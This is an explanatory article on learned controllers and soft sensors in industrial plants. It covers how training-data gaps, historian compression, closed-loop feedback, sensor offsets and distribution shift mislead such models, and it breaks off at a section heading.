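# Training-data bias and sensor faults in AI that controls industrial plants

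## What does an AI controller in a plant do, and what data does it depend on?

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and large heating or cooling systems run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers adjust valves, pumps and burners to keep those quantities where the operators want them. In most plants, an engineer wrote the rule that turns a measurement into an adjustment. For a learned controller, a program instead fits the rule to data, or finds it by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

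A learned controller depends on two kinds of data. Engineers need records of past or simulated operation to produce its control rule, and the controller needs live sensor readings to apply that rule. Either kind of data can be faulty even when the other is sound.

### The control loop

In one type of chemical reactor, a liquid reacts and gives off heat inside a stirred steel vessel. A valve controls how much coolant flows through a jacket around the vessel. Inside, a thermocouple (a junction of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature) measures the liquid's temperature. The operators want the liquid to be at 350 K, about 77 °C. This target is the setpoint, the value at which a control loop tries to hold a measured quantity.

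NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government handbook on the computer systems that run physical equipment, gives the standard description of such a loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the result to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a command to an actuator, which acts on the process. Suppose the liquid in the reactor warms to 352 K. The thermocouple's voltage changes, and electronics convert it to a temperature reading. The controller calculates that the reading is 2 K above the setpoint and opens the coolant valve further. The extra coolant removes more heat, so the next measurement is lower. Industrial loops repeat this cycle at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

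The reactor needs constant correction because its reaction speeds up as it warms. The activation energy determines how steeply the rate rises with temperature. At 73 kJ/mol, an ordinary textbook value, a reaction near 350 K runs about 7% faster for one extra kelvin, and twice as fast at 360 K. If the jacket is at 300 K, the same extra kelvin increases the heat flowing into it by only 2%, since the temperature difference grows from 50 K to 51 K. If the valve isn't adjusted, a small excess of heat can therefore cause thermal runaway, in which the faster reaction releases more heat and speeds up further until the reactant runs short.

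The controller has only sensor readings, which give partial information about the true state of the plant, such as the temperature throughout the liquid, the concentration of the reactant and the dirt on the jacket wall. A thermocouple measures the temperature at one spot, with a slight delay because heat takes time to reach the junction. Many parts of the true state have no sensor at all. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory in Darmstadt where each hot-water store has three temperature sensors. Because the water settles in layers, three sensors are too few to work out accurately how much heat a store holds, even though the factory has far more instruments than most.

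### Two conventional controllers

The usual controller for a loop like the reactor's is proportional-integral, or PI. It computes the valve opening $u$ from the error $e$, the reading minus the setpoint:

$$u = u_0 + K\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau}\int e\,dt\right)$$

Let the normal opening $u_0$ be 40%, the gain $K$ 4 percentage points per kelvin and the integral time $\tau$ ten minutes. A reading of 352 K opens the valve by 8 points at once, to 48%. If the reading stays at 352 K for five minutes, the integral term adds another 4 points, and it continues to grow until the reading returns to 350 K. The controller contains no description of the reaction and responds only to the error. A common variant, PID, adds a term for how fast the error is changing. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the process industries, places PID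 controllers at the lowest level of plant control.

At each step, model predictive control uses a model of the process to forecast what various sequences of valve movements would do over the next minutes or hours. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within stated limits (never above 360 K, say), carries out the first movement, and starts again from the next reading. According to Lawrence and colleagues, most of its successes so far have relied on models built from physics and chemistry. It generally controls better than PID, though not always by enough to justify the work. In the simulations in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), model predictive control with limits performed best, but a well-built PID controller was also among the better performers and needed only three parameters and simple tuning.

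### Where learning enters

Machine learning can enter this arrangement at the measurement, at the setpoint or at the action itself.

At the measurement stage, AI takes the form of a soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, such as product concentration in the reactor, from easier measurements. Lawrence and colleagues note that plants often sample such quality variables only once per eight-hour shift or once a day. A soft sensor fills the gap with a continuous estimate from temperature, pressure and flow. It complements PI controllers and model predictive control by giving them an estimate they can work on. If the estimates hold up during a trial period, engineers can connect the soft sensor to a control loop like an instrument. One of the controller's readings is then a prediction, with whatever errors the training records left in it.

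A model that recommends setpoints works one level above the PI controller, which holds a setpoint but does not evaluate it. For the reactor, the model might suggest 347 K instead of 350 K today because the feed is purer than usual. An operator might decide whether to accept the suggestion, and the PI controller would still hold the reactor at the chosen temperature. Detailed process simulations can show whether a setpoint is sensible, but they may take hours to run. Much of a learned model's appeal is that it approximates their results in seconds.

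A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a process much like the reactor, where the state consists of temperature and concentration, the available actions include a high coolant flow, and a policy assigns an action to every state. A PI controller is also a policy, but one small enough for an engineer to check by hand. A learned policy may take in dozens of readings and contain thousands of fitted numbers. Its appeal is that it can, for example, open the coolant valve as soon as the feed rate rises, before the temperature changes.

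Most learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Many versions also train a critic, a learned model that predicts how good the outcome of a given action in a given state will be. For a reactor at 355 K, a sound critic should score a 60% valve opening above a 20% one. The program usually tries actions in a simulator, because random valve movements are undesirable in a working reactor. Offline reinforcement learning learns only from records of past operation. Google DeepMind's controller for data-centre cooling and DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations, both drew on operating records.

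A policy does most of its computing during training, whereas model predictive control does it during operation. Lawrence and colleagues rate a policy's computing needs in operation as negligible and its handling of limits as immature. Model predictive control includes the 360 K limit in the problem it solves at every step. A policy has typically only been penalized for exceeding 360 K during training, which is weaker protection unless engineers add a hard restriction from outside.

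### The records and the protective system

Plants store past sensor readings and control actions in a database called a historian. The reactor's historian would hold years of thermocouple readings and valve positions, mostly from quiet days near 350 K. Soft sensors usually learn from such data. Policies trained in simulators depend on plant data less directly, because engineers use measurements to calibrate and check the simulator. In the Darmstadt project, the calibrated simulator matched measured totals over two days to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of its calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of remaining model error or faulty measurements.

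A hazardous plant relies for protection on a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the controller and uses its own sensors and logic to bring the plant to a safe state. For the reactor, this system might consist of a second thermocouple, a simple logic unit and a valve that shuts off the feed at 365 K. NIST explains that the two systems are separate because a failure of the ordinary control system should not disable the protective one. Some modern designs let the two exchange information or even put them in one device, but the protective part must still meet its own international standard, IEC 61511.

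The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences, and lists chemical plant control among them. It defines safety risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when that risk falls below a level society tolerates. By this definition, the reactor's controller is safety-critical even with a safety instrumented system behind it, because each bad valve movement that pushes the temperature towards 365 K is another occasion on which the shut-off has to work. Mistakes by an office air-conditioning controller are usually less serious, causing discomfort or wasted electricity. Much of the experimental evidence on learned controllers comes from buildings and simulations,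 so it applies only partly to a hazardous reactor.

### How far plants use it today

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort plant automation into numbered levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight partner agencies, gives examples of machine learning for each level. Some of these uses are established, and others are only potential.

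| Level | What sits there | Examples of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of the data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
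| 4–5 | Business networks | Workflow tools, including large language models |

Most of these uses warn or advise, and policies that act directly on a process are rarer. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement learning controller after the controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers together run the unit that removes acid gases. The company trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still apply. It reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. These are a vendor's early figures,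 published while a detailed evaluation was still under way and without a description of the baseline.

Evonik described an advisory system in November 2026. Its Oxeno business uses a model called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium to recommend operating points, including for the energy-intensive separation of 1-butene, and the operator makes the final decision. The company reports around 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications. Because historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, the team did not train COMPAS on them alone. It simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model that it had checked against real operation.

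At the Darmstadt factory, a learned policy chose settings every three minutes for a gas boiler, two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store, while ordinary local controllers ran the pumps and valves. Over 90 simulated days, energy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under the learned policy and 8.8 cents under the factory's rule-based controller. In a three-day test on the real system, the learned policy cost slightly more than the rules, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 K, against 1.1 K under the rules. The exact gap means little because the test was short and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the loss of the simulated advantage is harder to dismiss.

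Published research suggests that plants' use of AI lags well behind interest in it. Of 534 soft-sensor publications that Lawrence and colleagues classified, 414 used industrial data, but only 13 reported industrial use. The true share is probably higher, because companies do not publish everything they install. The same survey found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical equipment, and many of those used laboratory water tanks. Lademann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most studies of industrial energy systems were still done only in simulation.

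### Wrong lessons and wrong readings

A learned controller can take a bad action because it learned something untrue about the plant during training, or because a sensor is currently giving it a false reading. These causes are easy to confuse because people use the word "bias" for both.

Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the recorded data and the plant behaviour the model must predict. Suppose every record of the reactor comes from cool months, with the jacket at 300 K. In a heatwave, the jacket runs at 310 K for the same valve opening. The temperature difference that drives the cooling shrinks from 50 K to 40 K, so the heat removed falls by a fifth. A policy trained on the cool-month records will open the valve too little, even though the thermocouple is working perfectly.

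Sensor offset is a constant error in a reading. An error that grows slowly with time is called sensor drift. Suppose the records are excellent but the thermocouple reads 3 K low. When the controller holds the reading at 350 K, the liquid is really at 353 K, and the reaction runs about 24% faster than intended.

The old PI controller can cope with the heatwave until the valve is fully open, because its integral term keeps opening the valve while the reading stays high. It cannot correct the offset, and will hold the liquid at 353 K indefinitely. A learned policy is also vulnerable to the offset, and to the heatwave as well unless its designers build in something like the integral term. A sensor fault can also bias the training data. If a thermocouple reads 3 K low, its false readings are stored in the historian, and the next controller will learn from them.

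## How do a plant's own records come to misrepresent it?

A plant's data historian stores what instruments reported while operators and existing controllers tried to keep conditions steady. Even complete and accurate records can mislead, because a learned controller also needs data on the conditions that those operators and controllers were trying to avoid. People and software distort the records further when they edit or compress them, and faulty sensors add more errors. The hardest distortion to notice comes from the old controller, whose reactions can make a valve appear to have the opposite of its real effect.

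### Gaps in the records

If a reactor stays between 349 K and 351 K, ten years of readings contain almost nothing about how the reaction behaves at 356 K, and more readings from the same range would not help.

*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes an oil well where the modellers had only historical data and could run no tests. They fitted a model to a period when the pressure at the bottom of the well was about 75 to 80 kgf/cm². The well then ran for 34 days at around 85. Later the pressure fell as low as 70, where the well's steady behaviour was quite different from that in the fitting period. To cover the wider range, the modellers searched the archive for long stretches at a single operating point and averaged each one. These averages show where the well settles under given conditions, but not how it gets there.

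Records of a plant in transition are scarcer, since a well-run process is in steady state most of the time. Adding more history can make the problem worse. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) warns that the uninformative data in a single very large record overwhelms the informative data, and develops a way to fit one model to several separate segments instead. For the reactor, data from a few dozen hours of start-ups and setpoint changes may be more useful for fitting a model than data from the years of steady operation between them.

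Records from a narrow range of conditions are adequate for a model that will only be used in those conditions. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) gives the example of FrothSense+, a commercial product for flotation separators. Its historical training data represent the separators' normal operation, including disturbances, but the paper still considers it important to run statistical checks after fitting.

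The records are thinnest near an accident. Suppose the reactor overheats for ten hours in 100,000, or about eleven years. A model that always predicts normal operation would be right 99.99% of the time and useless for preventing a runaway. In *Auto-encoder based Model for High-dimensional Imbalanced Industrial Data*, Zhang and Bom (2021) faced this kind of imbalance in wafer-production data from the disk-drive maker Seagate. They weighted each class in inverse proportion to its number of examples, so that errors on the rare failures counted for more. Weighting would give the reactor's ten hours more influence in training, but it cannot supply examples of a kind of overheating that those hours don't include. The protective system also shuts off the feed at 365 K, so the historian has no readings from a fully fed reactor at 370 K.

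### Edits, delays and compression

Operators tend to switch a loop to manual when something is going wrong. Engineers who cut manual periods from the training data as abnormal therefore also remove many of the upsets. Keeping those periods without a label causes a different error. Suppose an operator hears by telephone that unusually reactive feed is on its way and opens the coolant valve early. The temperature still rises, though less than it would have. The historian records the valve opening and then the temperature rising, but not the telephone call. A model fitted to enough such episodes will associate extra coolant with heating. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to the pitfalls of process data, recommends checking the historian's mode tag, which shows whether a loop was in automatic or manual but not why the operator intervened.

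Laboratory measurements are scarce because someone has to take and analyse each sample, as Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka explain in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022). One sample per eight-hour shift yields 1,095 laboratory values a year, while a thermocouple logged every second yields over 31 million readings. A soft sensor that estimates composition from temperature can learn only from moments that have both measurements, so its training set has just 1,095 rows. The timestamps may also be wrong. If the analysis takes two hours and the historian stamps the result with its time of arrival, each composition is paired with temperatures from two hours after the sample was taken.

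Historians can also alter readings as they store them. To save space, many keep a new value only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set threshold, and draw a straight line between stored values when someone retrieves the data. With a threshold of 1 K, a steady oscillation of half a kelvin disappears, and the reactor looks steadier than it is. Interpolation can also reverse the order of events. Suppose the reading is 350 K from 10:00 onwards, the coolant valve sticks shut at 10:09, and the reading jumps to 353 K at 10:10. The historian stores only the 10:00 and 10:10 readings, so a query for 10:05 returns 351.5 K, and the temperature seems to have started rising nine minutes before the valve stuck. Some historians prevent this by also keeping the last reading before a jump.

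### How feedback reverses an effect

Everything so far concerns data that are missing or altered. Feedback can mislead a model even when every number in the historian is correct.

Suppose steam heats the reactor's feed before it enters the vessel. Let $y$ be the feed's temperature, $u$ the opening of the steam valve, and $d$ the effect of disturbances such as a cold delivery, all measured as departures from normal. Each extra percentage point of opening warms the feed by $g$ kelvin:

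$$y = g\,u + d$$

For every kelvin above normal, the controller closes the valve by $K$ points. Any other influence on the valve, such as a change of setpoint, enters as $r$:

$$u = r - K\,y$$

If each record is an average long enough for both equations to hold at once, substituting one into the other gives

$$u = \frac{r - K d}{1 + gK}, \qquad y = \frac{g\,r + d}{1 + gK}$$

An engineer who doesn't know $g$ might plot temperature against valve opening and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of $u$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $u$. If $r$ and $d$ are unrelated, the factor $(1+gK)^2$ cancels and the estimate is

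$$\hat g = \frac{g\,\mathrm{Var}\,r - K\,\mathrm{Var}\,d}{\mathrm{Var}\,r + K^2\,\mathrm{Var}\,d}$$

If the true effect $g$ is 2 and the controller's gain $K$ is 1.5, the estimate is 0.5/3.25, or about 0.15, when $r$ and $d$ have equal variances. That is less than a tenth of the true effect. When $r$ never varies, the estimate is −0.67, and steam appears to cool the feed. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on how many there are. To bring the estimate within 10% of the true effect, the variance of $r$ would have to be about 28 times that of $d$, so the swings in $r$ would have to be more than five times as large as those in $d$.

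A single cold delivery shows where the wrong sign comes from. Uncorrected, it would lower the temperature by 4 K, but the controller opens the valve by 1.5 points and the feed ends up only 1 K too cold. The historian records a wider valve and a colder feed. A warm delivery produces the opposite pair, and a line through the two points has a slope of −1/1.5, which depends only on the controller, not the heater. Methods based on correlation therefore recover the inverse of the feedback instead of the process, which *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) lists among the basic traps of such data. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same limit for cases where disturbances are large compared with deliberate signals. With a PI controller, the integral term brings the temperature back to its setpoint after every disturbance, so in long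 averages the valve moves a great deal and seems to have no effect.

Ordinary validation does not catch the error. The fitted line predicts well on records held back from the fitting, because under the old controller a wide-open steam valve does go with cold feed. But a new controller that relies on the line to choose its actions responds to cold feed by closing the steam valve, which makes the feed colder. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* notes that engineers usually assume their fitting and validation data come from the same unchanging distribution, an assumption that a change of controller can break. It describes a sugar mill where data recorded under the original PI controllers were poorly suited to designing their replacements. The model was inaccurate around the crossover frequency, roughly the speed of the fastest variations the new controller would have to correct.

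### When records made under control are still usable

Over decades, researchers in system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models to measured behaviour, have established when data from a controlled plant reveal the process. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), closed-loop data, which are recorded while the controller is running, probably come most often from normal operation, because switching off a production plant's controller costs too much.

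A time delay helps to separate cause from effect. The line above came from averages in which valve and temperature influenced each other within a single record. In minute-by-minute data, the valve's position can change only later temperatures, so a model that predicts the next temperature from earlier valve positions follows the order of cause and effect. *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, Enqvist's lecture course at Linköping, lists such a delay among its basic assumptions and requires it either in the controller or in both the process and the model. A historian can easily destroy this delay by interpolating between readings, as the 10:05 value shows.

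A delay isn't enough when disturbances persist. If a cold delivery takes an hour to pass through the heater, the valve has already responded to it by the time of the next temperature reading, which is still low because of it. The model therefore also needs a noise model, which describes how disturbances develop over time. Enqvist demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a simple process under PI control. A model with the right structure for the process but no proper noise model gives a biased answer. Adding a noise model of the right form gives an accurate answer from the same data. In a more worrying example from the Linköping exercises, a standard frequency analysis produces a peak that does not exist in the process. The peak has a narrow uncertainty band, so an engineer who didn't already know the answer would have good reason to believe in it.

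Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, analysed the factors behind this bias. In Enqvist's version, the squared bias $|B|^2$ at any given frequency is

$$|B|^2 = \frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e}{\Phi_u}\cdot|H_0 - H|^2$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the random shocks behind the disturbances, $\Phi_u$ is the power of the valve's movements, $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of that power due to feedback, and $H_0 - H$ is the error in the noise model. Because the terms multiply, one very small factor can keep the bias small. An engineer can reduce the bias by improving the noise model or by making the valve move more for reasons unrelated to the disturbances.

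Without any such movement, even a correct noise model may not give a unique answer. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a case of this kind in general terms. To put numbers on it, suppose the true process is

$$y(t) = 0.8\,y(t-1) + 0.5\,u(t-1) + e(t)$$

where $e(t)$ is a fresh random shock, and the controller always sets $u(t) = -0.6\,y(t)$. Substituting the controller into the process leaves $y(t) = 0.5\,y(t-1) + e(t)$. A rival model with 0.2 in place of 0.8 and −0.5 in place of +0.5 reduces to exactly the same equation. The records fit both equally well, although the two disagree about which way the valve works. As Gustavsson and colleagues point out, knowing the controller's gain does not resolve the ambiguity.

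Changing the controller's gain makes it possible to tell the true model from its rival. If the controller runs for a while at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the true model predicts that 0.7 of each deviation carries over to the next step, while the rival predicts 0.3. *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* proves that switching between enough different linear controllers always makes a process as identifiable as it would be without feedback, and that the number needed depends only on how many inputs and outputs the process has. Records from before and after an old retuning may therefore be unusually valuable, provided someone noted the date. Engineers can also add test signals, for example by stepping the reactor's setpoint between 348 K and 352 K at irregular intervals. These signals reduce production somewhat, but Gustavsson and colleagues found that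 feedback does not necessarily make the resulting estimates less accurate, and that the best possible test may even include feedback.

Neural networks have the same problem. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) trained them on data from a simulated robot that a simple controller steered towards a target. They scored each model's predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A direct method, which learns from the recorded inputs and ignores the feedback, fell from 82.9 to −7.0 as measurement noise increased twentyfold. An indirect method, which learns from the deliberate test signal and uses the known control rule to infer the process, fell only from 86.7 to 60.9. When the test signal was weak, the direct method scored −28 even on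 noise-free data, although its model still behaved correctly as long as the original controller was in the loop.

The indirect method is harder to apply to a plant's old records than to a simulation. Enqvist says it requires a known controller, a measured reference signal, and no unmodelled effects such as a valve reaching its limit. Few plants could meet all these requirements over ten years of retuning and manual operation. Direct methods need an accurate noise model instead, but Meroi and colleagues note that the complex disturbances in real systems often rule that out.

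### Sensor errors stored as fact

Random errors in a reading do not average out when the reading is an input to a model. They make the input's effect look smaller. If the true input $x$ varies with variance $\mathrm{Var}\,x$, and unrelated errors with variance $\mathrm{Var}\,e$ are added to it, a straight-line fit multiplies the true effect by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,x}{\mathrm{Var}\,x + \mathrm{Var}\,e}$$

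The reaction in the vessel speeds up by about 7% per kelvin. If the true temperature has a standard deviation of 1 K and the thermocouple's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the true temperature accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the variance in the readings. The fitted effect is the true effect multiplied by this factor, or 5.6% per kelvin. If better control halves the true temperature's standard deviation, the factor drops to 0.5 and the fitted effect to 3.5% per kelvin, so a model fitted to a steadier plant's records underestimates the reaction's sensitivity to temperature by more.

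The smaller slope is the best choice for predicting the reaction rate from an equally noisy reading, since part of any unusual reading is probably error, but it is wrong by half for deciding how far to change the temperature. Feedback can add to the problem because the controller responds to a measurement error as if it were a real change, which carries the error into the valve position. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) explains that significant sensor noise biases the modelling method it studies even without feedback, and more so with it, though the bias left after accounting for feedback is sometimes too small to justify a more complex method.

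A constant offset behaves quite differently. Suppose an outcome depends on the true temperature as $\alpha + \beta x$, and the sensor reports $x + b$. The same relation in terms of the reading is

$$\alpha + \beta x = (\alpha - \beta b) + \beta\,(x + b)$$

If a sensor is off by a constant amount throughout training, a linear model's fitted constant absorbs the whole offset and its slope is unaffected. A more flexible model makes a similar adjustment. For example, if a reactor's thermocouple read 3 K low throughout training, a soft sensor for the reaction rate has learned to pair a reading of 350 K with the rate at a true 353 K. Its estimates will be right as long as the offset stays the same.

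Then a technician recalibrates the thermocouple. The PI controller still holds the reading at 350 K, but the liquid is now actually at 350 K, and the reaction runs about 19% slower than before. The soft sensor's inputs haven't changed, so it gives the same estimate as before, which is now wrong, and no check on those inputs alone would raise an alarm. If engineers later retrain it on old and new readings without marking the date of the recalibration, it will have to fit two different relations between its inputs and the quantity it estimates.

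A sensor offset is harmless only if it is constant and the model learned everything from the readings. If the sensor reads 3 K low, a fixed limit of 360 K set by an engineer would allow a true temperature of 363 K. A model that includes a physical heat balance would also make errors, because the balance holds for true temperatures.

### Experiments with inaccurate training records

*Exploring the Impact of Dataset Accuracy on Machinery Functional Safety* (Iyenghar, 2024) tested a predictive-maintenance system for manufacturing by introducing errors into its data. Performance fell, and Iyenghar identified sensor noise, labelling errors, missing data and outliers as contributors. These experiments are only indirect evidence about control, because a poor maintenance forecast leads mainly to unplanned downtime, whereas a controller would move a valve in response to the same error.

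In a 2025 experiment closer to the recalibration example, Adams, DeCollo and colleagues corrupted the training data and kept the test data clean. Their paper, *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, used 2,205 observations from a hydraulic system with 17 sensors. The models judged the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and pressure accumulator from the mean and variance of each sensor's signal. With uncorrupted data, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) was right 97% to 99.7% of the time using the means alone.

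A fault of any size in a single sensor generally left accuracy unchanged, but that result is an average over all 17 sensors and could hide a serious loss from a fault in an important one. When the team corrupted several sensors, the type of error mattered. Offsets, which shift a signal's mean but not its variance, quickly degraded the models that used means and had no effect on those that used variances. Random noise did roughly the reverse. When the team added noise starting with the least important sensors, the models based on means began to lose accuracy only after more than ten sensors were noisy. Random forests held up better than single decision trees.

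Adams and colleagues conclude that larger sets of sensors and more complex models may be preferable where faults are likely. This advice suits equipment whose instruments overlap, as they evidently did in their study. It is less useful for a loop like the reactor's, which depends on a single thermocouple.

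## Why do predictions go wrong when the plant leaves familiar conditions?

A model fitted to accurate records can still be badly wrong just outside the range they cover. Beyond the last data point, its prediction depends on the type of formula the engineer chose, and fitting the model does not test whether that formula holds there.

The reactor's reaction rate roughly doubles every 10 K. If the plant's historical records cover only 340 to 350 K, a straight line fits them well but underestimates the rate at higher temperatures.

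| Temperature | True rate | Straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 1.41 | 1.5 | +6% |
| 350 K | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 360 K | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| 370 K | 8 | 4 | −50% |

Heat release is proportional to the reaction rate, so at 370 K the line underestimates it by half. The error in the heating speed is larger. Suppose heat release and cooling balance at 350 K with the jacket at 300 K. At 370 K the jacket removes 1.4 times as much heat as it did at 350 K. The line predicts that heat release doubles, which would exceed cooling by 0.6 times the 350 K value. Heat release actually quadruples, so it exceeds cooling by 2.6 times that value. The liquid therefore heats up more than four times as fast as the model predicts.

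A model built from decision trees makes a different error. It predicts a constant outside the range of its training data, so at 370 K it would predict a rate of about 2, a quarter of the true value.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift can affect the inputs a model receives, the output it predicts, or the relation between them.

An input shift, or covariate shift, changes how often each input value occurs but not how the output depends on the inputs. For example, a new feedstock might raise the reactant concentration in the feed from 10% to 14%. The reaction still follows the same law, but a model fitted to concentrations between 9% and 11% now has to extrapolate.

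An output shift, or label shift, changes how often each outcome occurs, while a given outcome still produces the same readings. Suppose a model uses temperatures to judge whether a heat exchanger is fouled (coated with dirt). One ambiguous pattern of readings appears in 30% of fouled hours and 10% of clean ones. If the exchanger was fouled in 10% of the training records, the probability of fouling when this pattern appears is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. If dirtier cooling water then raises the share of fouled hours to 40%, the correct probability becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or 67%, but the old model still gives 25%.

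The third kind, concept drift, is a change in the relation between the inputs and the output. For example, a new catalyst that is twice as active doubles the reaction rate at 350 K. A model trained on the old catalyst then predicts half the true rate, even if every input stays in its usual range.

The same event can cause different kinds of shift, depending on which measurements the model receives. A heatwave that warms the reactor's jacket causes an input shift if the model receives the jacket temperature. If the model receives only the valve opening, the heatwave changes the relation between its input and the output, because the same opening now removes less heat.

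*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a project with Samsung, reports the first two kinds of shift in semiconductor production data. Typical sensor readings rose gradually over time, and the quality measurements that the soft sensor had to predict rose from month to month. These trends alone are not enough to tell whether the relation between sensor readings and quality also changed.

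### Why a good test score can mislead

Engineers normally test a model on records they held back from the fitting. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. If the reactor's temperatures are spread evenly between 340 K and 350 K, the best straight line has an R² of 0.99 on held-back records from that range. The same line predicts a rate of 3.9 at 370 K.

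*Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026) compared plain models with models that had built-in physics. Their errors differed by well under 1% of the vessel's maximum power. Outside the range of the training data, however, the plain models often produced physically implausible curves, especially those made with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

The choice of test records can further inflate a model's measured accuracy. Suppose engineers randomly select 20% of the rows for testing from a log with one row per second. The chance that both neighbours of a test row are also test rows is 0.2², or 4%, so 96% of test rows have an immediate neighbour in the training data. The reactor hardly changes in a second, so a model can score well by copying the answer from the neighbouring row. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based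 science, warns against random splits of time series and points instead to tests that hold back whole blocks of time.

Even with the rows kept in time order, a test can overstate how well a model will work in unfamiliar conditions. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a leak detector with a reported accuracy of 100%. The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water, with one 30-second recording for each combination of flow condition and leak state (no leak, one hole or two). Accuracy was 93.3% when the detector was trained on the earlier part of every recording and tested on the rest. It fell to 62.6% when all recordings of the tested flow condition were withheld from training, and to 59.1% when the flow velocities were also removed from the inputs. Guessing would give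 33%.

The detector was 59.1% accurate, raising a false alarm in 34.1% of leak-free windows and missing 10.2% of windows with a leak. On the nine flow conditions used for the original claim, accuracy was 50.9%. These error rates apply to one small rig, but the comparison is useful for any plant model. The first test split the data chronologically, but it still overstated the detector's accuracy because every flow condition appeared in both the training and test data.

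*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) reports tests of six models on data from a working plant in China that sinters iron ore, fusing it into lumps for steelmaking. The models predicted the product's chemistry, using 2,283 two-hour samples covering about seven months. When the samples were randomly shuffled, all six models did reasonably well, with squared errors between 24% and 46% of the variance. When the models were trained on the first 1,500 samples and tested on later ones, the five comparison models had average R² values from −1.5 to −119. The sixth, which retrains itself when its inputs shift, reached only 0.23. Shuffling had put neighbouring samples in both the training and test sets, and had also spread every month's conditions across the training data. The results don't show how much each of these effects contributed to the better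 scores.

### Reweighting and borrowing records

Engineers can partly correct an input shift by giving some records more influence than others. The standard weight for a record with inputs $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{use}}$ and $p_{\text{train}}$ measure how common those inputs are in use and in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded hours were between 355 K and 360 K, and the reactor will now spend half its time there. Each of those hours gets a weight of 50, and each of the others about 0.5. The fit improves where it matters, but the estimates become less precise, because the weighted records are worth only about 400 equally weighted hours. At 370 K the method fails completely, because $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero there. Reweighting inputs also does nothing about a new catalyst, since the old records describe the wrong relation.

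Records from similar equipment can fill some of the gaps. *A Novel Method for Designing Transferable Soft Sensors and Its Application* (Shahabadi Farahani, Nadali and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on five gas turbines at one power plant. A soft sensor for power output had an average squared error of 0.0032 on the turbine it was trained on and 0.0197 on another. Training a network to use features that are similar on both machines reduced the second error to 0.0090. This method requires readings from the new turbine but no measurements of its power. Ordinary training on all four other turbines reduced the error to 0.0067, and combining the two approaches reduced it to 0.0049. Training on more varied records therefore reduced the error more than the special method did alone, at least among machines of the same type at the same site.

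### How soft sensors degrade

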